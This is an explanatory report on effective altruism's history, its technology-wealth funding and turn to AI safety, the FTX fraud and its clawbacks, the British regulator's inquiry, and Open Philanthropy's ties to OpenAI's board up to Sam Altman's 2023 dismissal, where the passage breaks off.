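# Effective altruism under economic and political pressure: technology donors, AI-safety funding and public criticism

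## What effective altruism is and how it became tied to technology wealth and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with the resources available. People in it donate to charities that they think save the most lives per dollar, choose careers by the same standard, and fund research on where money does the most good. The movement grew in the 2010s with a focus on malaria, extreme poverty and the treatment of farm animals. Since then, a large part of it has turned to AI safety, meaning research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Much of its money comes from technology fortunes. Both the shift to AI safety and the source of the money have drawn criticism, most loudly in September 2026, when Trump administration officials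 attacked the movement by name, according to Herb Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

Effective altruism has no official definition. The nearest thing to one comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found the movement. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes two linked projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the findings. "Good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, though MacAskill treats this as a first approximation.

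### The founding argument

The idea that everyone's wellbeing counts equally has an older source, the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote it in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute. He started from a premise he expected most people to accept, that it is bad when someone suffers or dies for want of food, shelter or a doctor. He added the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. A person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. The principle applies however far away the child is and however many other people could help, so it also covers a stranger ten thousand miles away whom millions of others are ignoring. Singer concluded that people in rich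 countries who buy clothes to look well-dressed, when the money could keep someone from starving, are doing something wrong rather than merely failing to be generous.

Singer spent little time on which relief organisation should get the money. He thought that experts on the ground could direct aid to Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on the same block. The founders of EA kept his view of distance, but they dropped the duty to give and made where money does the most good their main subject. MacAskill reports that 80% of the community leaders who answered a 2015 survey wanted no requirement of personal sacrifice in the definition of EA. There was also a practical reason to drop the duty, because early organisers had found that presenting donation as an opportunity persuaded more people than presenting it as an obligation.

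GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007 by two former hedge-fund analysts, did much of the early work on that question. Over nineteen years it has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, and GiveWell (2026) estimates that this money will save more than 235,000 lives.

A comparison by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shows why the choice of charity might matter so much. Suppose a donor has $40,000 to spend on blindness. Training one guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about that much. Surgery for trachoma, an eye disease common in parts of Africa, costs less than $20 per patient cured by the estimate Ord used, so the same sum would cure more than 2,000 people. Ord admits that this exact choice rarely arises in real health budgets and that the underlying estimates are rough, but he argues that the gaps are too wide for this to matter. Across 108 health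 programmes in a standard reference work, the best produced about 15,000 times as much health per dollar as the worst. Even if the best were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still produce about 150 times as much.

The gaps are much smaller among programmes that have passed serious scrutiny. In March 2020 GiveWell made two grants to the same charity for the same malaria medicine. It estimated the cost per life saved at $8,000 in Chad and $2,000 in Burkina Faso (GiveWell, 2021). The difference is largely because malaria kills more people in Burkina Faso. GiveWell calls such estimates highly uncertain and does not rely on them alone.

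Effective altruists compare problems as well as charities. They usually judge a problem by its importance (how much good solving it would do), neglectedness (how little money and effort it already gets) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring), and it has to do well on all three. The movement's introductory web page, *Frequent questions & honest objections*, gives the example of animal welfare: if it attracted so much funding that it stopped being neglected, an extra dollar might do more elsewhere, however large the problem remained. Judging problems this way favours causes that other donors ignore, which partly explains why people who had started with bed nets considered AI when few other philanthropists did.

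### From malaria to AI

In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The two groups then needed a shared legal entity to pay staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). They did not expect the public to hear of it, and the movement got its name from that vote more or less by accident.

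Career advice in effective altruism soon raised the possibility that someone who wants to help the poor could do more by becoming a banker and giving the salary away than by becoming an aid worker. Effective altruists call this earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The practice gave the movement a reason to welcome high earners in finance and technology. Its most famous practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. *Frequent questions & honest objections* concedes that people in the early movement sometimes overemphasised earning to give. In the 2024 EA Survey, 15% of respondents named it as their main career strategy, up from 10.2% in 2022.

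The path to AI had several steps, and a person can get off at any of them:

1. If distance in space makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in time makes none either, and people not yet born count as much as people alive today.
2. Far more people may live in the future than have ever lived. Longtermism is the view, built on this, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.
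3. The surest way to lose all that value is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Preventing one such event would outweigh almost any other good deed.
4. Advanced AI is among the likeliest sources of such a catastrophe, and for years very few people worked on preventing it, so it scores well on importance and neglectedness.
5. Nobody can run a controlled trial on human extinction, so a donor has to accept expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, in place of measured results.

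Suppose a $10 million grant lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, a quarter of the roughly $5,000 per life that GiveWell estimated for malaria medicine. This calculation counts only people alive today, so someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two can favor the grant without relying on longtermism. But the result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. If that figure is a hundred times too high, malaria medicine saves far more lives per dollar. Much of the disagreement between effective altruists who fund AI safety and those who fund global health is about how far to trust such estimates.

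People worried about AI were part of effective altruism from the start, rather than joining late and taking over a movement about poverty. In 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, wrote an entry on "effective altruism" that described preparing for such intelligence as the most effectively altruistic work available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, inspired LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking where hundreds of future effective altruists first came across the movement. According to MacAskill, endorsers of CEA's definition of effective altruism included the Future of Life Institute and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both concerned with AI risk.

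The movement's priorities have shifted towards AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the EA Survey, found global health and poverty far ahead of every other cause in 2015. Its 2019 survey still ranked global poverty first, with climate change second and AI risk third. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that by 2024 about 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health. AI had a slight lead as the single top priority, at 35% against 30% for global health.

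Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to people alive now, compared with 30% and 46% among less engaged respondents. So the people who staff the organisations and attend the conferences probably favour AI safety more than the wider circle of donors does.

Concern about AI also changed where effective altruists worked. Many took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could do enormous good but might destroy humanity unless somebody made it safe, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). As a result, some effective altruists earn salaries from and own shares in companies whose products others in the movement spend their careers trying to restrain.

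### Who gives, who advises and who receives

The largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In August 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to buy some 90 million bed nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell researched and recommended the grant and contributed $64 million, while Good Ventures gave the other $212 million through Coefficient Giving. GiveWell expects the nets to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death averted.

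| Role | Main organisations | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving money | Good Ventures; individual donors, including more than 11,000 people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge | Supply the funds |
| Choosing where it goes | Coefficient Giving; GiveWell; EA Funds, which CEA now runs | Research causes and charities, recommend or make grants |
| Running the community | CEA; 80,000 Hours | Conferences, the EA Forum, support for local groups, career advice |
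| Receiving money | Against Malaria Foundation; The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals; AI-safety research and policy groups | Carry out the work |

An AI-safety grant follows much the same route but is harder for outsiders to check, which matters in disputes over such grants. Several independent evaluators publish assessments of health and animal charities, so an outsider can compare a grantmaker's reasoning with theirs. For AI risks, Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator, according to Lucas Moore's *updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, although several other organisations make grants in the field.

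The movement has no central authority: CEA issues no orders, and anyone may start a group. Its funding, however, is concentrated. Moore counts more than 70 organisations that raise or direct donations on effective altruist principles, and estimates that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money. An organisation that loses Coefficient Giving's support may have few other funders to turn to, particularly if it works on AI. Critics have a fair case when they say that a small number of grantmakers have a great deal of influence, though it is a mistake to call the movement a centrally run conspiracy.

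### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism (EA) has no membership list and no official leader. A few philosophers and grantmakers have unusual influence, and MacAskill writes of "leaders" of the community, but nobody elected them and they cannot expel anyone. Some people who work at EA-funded organisations avoid the label, while other people use it after reading a book and donating once.

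This makes it hard to say what effective altruists are like, but the best evidence is the EA Survey. Forlini cites the 2024 edition, whose respondents were 70% left-leaning, 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. All four figures match the published results, although Forlini credits the survey to the EA Forum, where Rethink Priorities posted it, rather than to Rethink Priorities itself. The 70% includes both the left and the centre-left. Another 11.9% placed themselves in the centre, 7.3% called themselves libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Of those who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25.

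The survey results call for some caution because the 2,078 respondents chose to take part and, as Rethink Priorities points out, nobody knows the movement's true make-up to compare them against. Turnout had also fallen by about 40% since 2022. The share of respondents on the left, as opposed to the centre-left, fell too, and one reader suggested that scandals had driven leftists out. Among people Rethink Priorities could track between surveys, leftists were no more likely than centrists to stop responding, but about 27% of the leftists who answered both times had moved to the centre-left. In this group, the decline seems to be due more to people changing their views than to people leaving.

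Without a membership list, the claim that a person or company is "tied to effective altruism" can rest on strong or weak evidence. Critics often don't distinguish between four kinds of tie.

The plainest sign that someone is an effective altruist is that they say so. This is good evidence of belief, but silence is weaker evidence of disbelief, because people may drop the label once it becomes a liability.

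A grant shows that the grantmaker thought a project was worth paying for. It can give the funder influence, especially over a recipient with no other large donor, but it does not show that the recipient shares the funder's philosophy. For example, a health worker who distributes bed nets in Congo with money from Good Ventures may never have heard of Peter Singer.

Employment and family ties, such as a former job at CEA or a marriage to a grantmaker, show who knows whom. They can also create conflicts of interest that are worth disclosing whatever the people involved believe.

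Shared ideas are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Very few of them can have any connection to effective altruism, whose largest surveys draw a few thousand people.

Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist. Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, says Daniela Amodei has close links to the movement. Both can be right, because a person can work with effective altruists, take their money or belong to their families without identifying as one.

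## The FTX collapse and the loss of a major donor

Sam Bankman-Fried called himself an effective altruist, worked briefly for CEA, hired people from the movement and became one of its largest donors. In November 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and customers learned that billions of dollars they had deposited were missing. Some of that money had very likely gone to charities.

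### From earning to give to the Future Fund

In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a physics student who wanted to help animals, and suggested that he might do more good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and gave away about half his salary. He left in September 2017, spent a short time at CEA, and by November had co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. The philosopher Torres (2026), a former longtermist and now one of the movement's fiercest critics, overstates Bankman-Fried's time at CEA as a year in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Many of Alameda's first employees were effective altruists. In 2019 Bankman-Fried founded FTX, where customers deposited money to trade, and he kept control of Alameda, which also traded there. Caroline Ellison, another effective altruist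 from Jane Street, later ran Alameda.

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to make grants and investments that would "improve humanity's long-term prospects" (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Nick Beckstead, a philosopher formerly at Open Philanthropy, led the team, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By September it had committed about $160 million.

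How much of this went to AI is harder to determine. *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million in AI-related grants and investments by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, but $500 million of that was a single purchase of shares in Anthropic. If the remaining $30 million or so all came from the Future Fund, it would be about a fifth of what the fund had committed.

FTX collapsed within ten days. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's five staff and advisers had resigned the day before, writing that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for their grants. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity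 FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that they also expected that many grants they had already promised would never be paid. Some organisations lost money they had planned around, and others soon had to worry about money they had already spent.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ellison, who had pleaded guilty and testified against him, got two years. Two other executives who cooperated, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, avoided prison.

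### How customers' money could reach a charity

FTX was supposed to hold customers' deposits, but for much of its history it had no bank account for dollar deposits, so it told customers to wire their money to accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda spent the dollars, while customers still saw a full balance. Wang, who had written much of FTX's software, testified that Bankman-Fried had him exempt Alameda from the rule that no account could fall below zero. Alameda could then withdraw more than its balance, which in practice meant taking other customers' deposits.

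Alameda mixed FTX customers' deposits with trading profits and loans from banks and crypto lenders, then used the pooled money for venture investments, property in the Bahamas, political donations and grants. Nobody can say whether a particular grant consisted of stolen deposits, but Alameda could not have kept paying for all of this, including the grants, without them. Some effective altruists nonetheless concluded that only a fraction of what the Future Fund gave away should count as stolen, which may be right as accounting.

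Accounts of the fraud's size differ mainly because they include different victims. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, gives $8 billion, and Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* gives $10 billion for customers and investors together. Kaplan put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

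Most customers eventually got back the dollar value of their accounts as of November 2022, with interest, but cryptocurrency prices were very low that month, so customers missed the recovery. The money came from selling what FTX and Alameda owned, including the Anthropic shares. Bankman-Fried's companies had bought about 8% of Anthropic in 2022. The bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's assets to pay its creditors, sold the stake in two rounds in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), puts Anthropic's value when it went public in November 2026 at around $1.5 trillion. Even if new share issues had halved the stake to 4%, it would have been worth $60 billion.

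Some people have taken the Anthropic investment as evidence that FTX was solvent in the long run. Kaplan kept the stake's later value out of the trial, and at sentencing he compared the argument to a thief asking for leniency after winning in Las Vegas with stolen money. FTX's customers had never agreed to the investment, so its success doesn't affect whether Bankman-Fried stole from them.

### Clawbacks

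A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's legal demand for the return of past payments, including donations. Under US law, an estate can usually recover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state law often allows longer. It can recover payments the company made to defraud its creditors. It can also recover payments the company made while insolvent if the company received less than fair value in return, regardless of intent. A donor gets nothing of monetary value for a gift, so a charity may have to repay a donation it accepted innocently. A contractor who did work at a market price has a much better defence. Congress protected some donations by individuals from such claims, but not donations by companies.

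The law left open what grantees ought to do before anyone sued them. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued that if stealing the money was wrong, then keeping it for good causes was wrong too, because the donor had no right to decide how it was spent. The EA Forum's advice at the time was more cautious, telling grantees that they probably shouldn't return money yet and should wait for a proper legal channel. The hardest cases involved money already spent. In the discussion of *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, one commenter wanted to treat people more leniently than charities, because someone who had worked for a grant could have sold that labour elsewhere, whereas a cancer charity that spent $500,000 of a fraudster's money on research was no worse off than if it had never received it.

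The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that then housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. The American charity asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, guessed that Open Philanthropy, also funded by a technology fortune, was covering the cost. Effective Ventures replied only that it had already secured the funds and would not use new donations. The British charity returned $4,246,503, bringing the total to about $26.8 million. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* gives the same figure for FTX's donations.

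| Recipient | Money at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (US) | $22.5 million | Agreed to repay all of it |
| Effective Ventures (UK) | $4.2 million | Repaid all of it |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4.2 million | Returned about $1.7 million, and may have spent $0.6 million on legal fees |
| Manifold Markets and Manifund | At least $1,508,000 claimed, including a $500,000 grant | Still in litigation |

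The case of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events, shows what a clawback is like for a small organisation. In March 2022 it applied to the Future Fund for $500,000 to set up a charity programme. Successful traders could choose which charities received donations, according to co-founder Austin Chen. The programme ran for about two years and gave away most of the money. GiveWell received about $61,000, the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, about $38,000, and Rethink Priorities about $27,000.

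FTX's estate sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024. According to court filings cited in Piancey (2026), *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, the estate added the charity, by then called Manifund, as a defendant in July 2025 and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000. The extra million may relate to the Future Fund's separate seed funding for Manifold. Chen says that Manifund offered to return whatever it had not yet given away, but the case has continued. He estimates Manifund's unrestricted assets at about $400,000, so losing in full would cost it nearly four times that amount. FTX's creditors have so far recovered nothing from the grant, which was made at least partly at their expense.

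### What the British regulator found

In December 2022, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the safety of the British charity's money and its handling of conflicts of interest. Two of the charity's trustees had held roles at FTX's philanthropic arm. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, though the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) names neither.

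The Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set the FTX money aside, sought clearance from the National Crime Agency before dealing with it, and excluded the two trustees with conflicts of interest from decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

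The charity's governance before the collapse looks worse. Two trustees were involved with both the charity and the FTX Foundation, and it was sometimes unclear which one they were acting for. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The charity did not follow its financial rules or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Both conflicted trustees resigned during the inquiry.

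Effective Ventures (2024) said that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing" and welcomed the conclusion that it had "sought to put these things right", referring to weaknesses in its own governance. The Commission cleared the trustees of misconduct, but it also described a charity that had grown much faster than its controls and would have been poorly placed to question a large donor.

### What leaders had been told

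Questions about prior warnings arose almost at once. A commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, asked the team about Kerry Vaughan's claim that people in the movement had covered up serious misconduct by Bankman-Fried. Vaughan replied that the information came from friends who had worked at Alameda early on, and did not accuse the fund's team of having known about fraud.

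Charlotte Alter gave a much fuller account in *Time* in March 2023. About half of Alameda's staff had left in April 2018 after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm. Former colleagues told Alter that in 2018 and 2019 they had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that Bankman-Fried lied, refused to adopt ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. They said the leaders had largely treated this as a falling-out among colleagues. Alter's sources had left before FTX existed, and none claimed to have foreseen the theft of customers' money.

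MacAskill declined to answer *Time*'s questions while a law firm hired by Effective Ventures was investigating. He said in 2024 interviews that he had understood the 2018 split mostly as a management dispute. The firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check what the investigators learned about the earlier warnings.

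Defenders point out that professional investors put nearly $2 billion into FTX and also missed the fraud. That is a good reply to the charge that a few philosophers should have detected a hidden shortfall in an exchange's accounts. It is weaker against Alter's reporting, since most of those investors had probably never heard from the people who quit Alameda. The warnings didn't show that Bankman-Fried was a thief, but they did give reason to ask who kept his books and whether his companies had a functioning board before letting him benefit from the movement's reputation.

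In early 2022, MacAskill offered to connect Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of knowingly spreading a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he was flying on private jets and living in a $35 million penthouse. The story was certainly misleading, but it is much harder to establish that the people who repeated it knew that.

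### Whether the ideas caused the fraud

Critics say that the movement's ideas helped to cause the crime. Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt that earning to give proved "susceptible to the 'Ends justify the means' mentality". Scharpf writes that Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to justify a fraudulent empire. Torres cites MacAskill's academic work on careers, which defended sometimes taking a job at an "immoral" organisation to donate the salary. These criticisms combine several possible causes, and the evidence for each is quite different.

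The critics' best evidence concerns maximising, the idea that the right act is whichever produces the most good. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing should be followed only when doing so produced more good. She said his view had made her more willing to lie and steal over time. As a cooperating witness, she stood to gain from blaming him, but she had also admitted her own guilt, and her account fits what he said elsewhere. Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but had defrauded nobody, and he never argued at trial that charity had justified taking the money.

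Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk was more unusual than his utilitarianism. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, with some caveats, and would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who only maximises expected value would never stop. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is roughly one in 840.

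Ellison testified to a similar remark about a coin flip, and Kaplan cited it at sentencing. Effective altruists have a respectable argument for a mild version of this attitude. A second million dollars does far less for a rich person than the first, but a second million spent on bed nets saves nearly as many lives as the first, so someone who earns in order to give should accept more risk than someone who earns in order to spend. The argument fails when a bet can bankrupt customers, ruin grantees and discredit everyone associated with the donor. Bankman-Fried either left those losses out of his calculations or weighed them very badly.

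Deference to Sam Bankman-Fried as a wealthy donor probably helped him more than it motivated him. Very little of the trial was about this deference. The evidence for it comes from *Time*'s reporting and the Charity Commission's inquiry, and it bears on why people trusted him and why warnings led to so little action, but doesn't explain why he took the money.

Most of the evidence the jury heard resembled that in other financial frauds. Ellison testified that she prepared several versions of Alameda's balance sheet so that a lender would see a less alarming one, and that when lenders demanded their money in mid-2022, Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with customers' deposits. Shortly before the collapse, he assured the public that FTX's assets were fine. Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried knew he was committing crimes and had made a bad bet about getting caught. Wanting to keep a company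 alive is enough to explain why someone would conceal its losses, without any appeal to philosophy.

On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill replied that effective altruism had always rejected the reasoning critics blamed. He quoted his own earlier writing, in which he had warned that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. 80,000 Hours had advised readers years earlier that taking a seriously harmful job in order to donate is nearly always a mistake. Defenders add that thousands of people have earned to give without stealing. Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper in November 2022 that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had meant corporate public relations rather than his real convictions.

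These replies show that the movement did not teach fraud, and probably that its ideas seldom lead to it, but they don't refute Ellison's testimony. Most plausibly, ordinary motives and missing controls made the fraud possible, while maximising and an extreme tolerance for risk made it easier for a few people to go along with. A warning that breaking rules rarely works out in practice also deters less than a flat prohibition, because a sufficiently confident person can always decide that their case is the exception.

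### What changed

The reforms that followed mostly concerned organisations rather than ideas. The Charity Commission reported that Effective Ventures had strengthened its finance and legal teams and its policies. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would spin off CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects as independent organisations. In an exchange collected in *All of Austin's Comments + Replies*, CEA gave the practical reason that the old structure needed two chief executives, one in each country, while a new one would need only one. Separation also limits the damage when a donor fails, because one project's liabilities no longer threaten the others.

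Zachary Robinson, who led the American charity through the crisis and now runs CEA, also thinks effective altruist organisations had put too much weight on shared values and too little on expertise when hiring. Changes to donor vetting are harder to verify. The Commission's account of the improvements covers conflicts of interest and financial control but no new checks on where large gifts come from. Better rules for trustees would not have revealed what Alameda was doing with deposits.

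Effective Ventures also put Wytham Abbey up for sale in 2024. It had bought the manor house, near Oxford, as a conference venue, and many critics saw the building as a symbol of a movement that had become too comfortable with money. Torres gives the price as $18.5 million and calls the purchase secret, although a *New Yorker* profile that Torres quotes to criticize the movement had mentioned it in August 2022. An Open Philanthropy grant, not FTX money, paid for the house. Torres adds that another group in the movement bought a chateau in the Czech Republic with Bankman-Fried's money.

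The wider losses are harder to undo. According to Robinson, they were tens of millions of dollars, years of people's work and public trust, which surveys have since tried to measure. CEA reports in *Building sustainable momentum* that participation in its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. CEA also merged with EA Funds, partly to widen the movement's sources of money.

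### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

On 11 September 2026 Manifund announced that it had hired Ellison, who had left custody in January. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Chen and Carol (2026) disclosed that she had started a trial on 13 July and become a full-time employee on 10 August, working with users under the name "Carol". Chen wrote that he believed in redemption, that Ellison had admitted her faults and served her time, and that her financial skills were useful. She had already built a tool that found several misrecorded transactions. He also said he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for the conference where he met his wife. Ellison apologised again and thanked him for a second chance.

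Most of the early reaction was hostile. Cate Hall, one of the first to comment, wrote that the decision showed terrible judgement and would hurt other organisations in the movement. Another reader noted how many of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. The pseudonym made the reaction worse, because users and donors had unknowingly dealt with a convicted fraudster for two months. Chen apologised for a "minor deception" but defended the choice, saying that famous people commonly work under other names.

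Robinson wrote that he believed in second chances, but that someone who has harmed a community has to earn its trust, and that moving from prison for financial crime to a job with influence over other people's donations was far too quick. CEA would reject anyone with a recent fraud conviction for a finance role. It would also stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its events. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) describes this as a ban. That is fair for CEA's events, but CEA has no power over Manifund's hiring, and Robinson said Manifund was free to hire whom it liked.

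Chen called CEA's response reasonable. He admitted the affair might mean "lights out" for Manifund and asked people not to treat a decision by an organisation with two full-time staff as one by the effective altruism movement. Few critics are likely to make that distinction. Davis's article in *Jacobin* ran in November under a photograph of Ellison, four days after Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about her and Bankman-Fried.

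The lawsuit makes Chen's case harder to make, because a charity that is resisting a claim by FTX's creditors now employs one of the people responsible for their losses. Chen has said he is considering a large personal donation to help settle the lawsuit, and would be more willing to pay if the community then accepted Ellison working at the charity.

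## OpenAI: a grant, a board seat and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's executive director also joined OpenAI's board. Six years later the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Investors blamed effective altruism for nearly destroying the company, while some effective altruists thought the movement should never have helped to build it.

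### What the $30 million was for

OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy would receive no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

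Open Philanthropy said plainly that it wanted influence. It thought OpenAI's research was probably worth supporting in its own right, but the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within twenty years, the laboratories building it would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing its risks. A funder close to one of those laboratories could push for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), make the subject more respectable, and react faster to events. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy also said it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

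OpenAI had launched with a promise to spread AI as broadly as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed on this important point because it thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no remaining clear disagreement, though it expected some in future.

Open Philanthropy had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the grant page. It also wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers. It did not say which advisers, but at least two of its technical advisers drew salaries from OpenAI. The disclosure lets readers discount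 the judgement, but I doubt that a government funder would have let the same people make it.

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it published the amount and its reasons. But Scribner, writing about the Trump administration's attacks of September 2026, says Open Philanthropy "reportedly" made it.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had quit OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

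### The board in November 2023

OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed both organizations, and its independent directors held no shares. Three directors left during 2023 for separate reasons, leaving six on the board.

| Director | Position | Tie to effective altruism | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None known | Lost his job and his seat |
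| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | None known | Lost his seat, then resigned |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None known | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None known, though he sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | AI-policy researcher at Georgetown University | Former Open Philanthropy employee; Open Philanthropy was the main early funder of her research centre | Voted for it |
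| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Voted for it |

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism through jobs and trusteeships. These ties were stronger than the ones critics often cite, and they are decent evidence that both women took the movement's concerns about AI seriously.

### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman on a video call. Its public statement, OpenAI (2023), said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people, including the director of research, were leaving.

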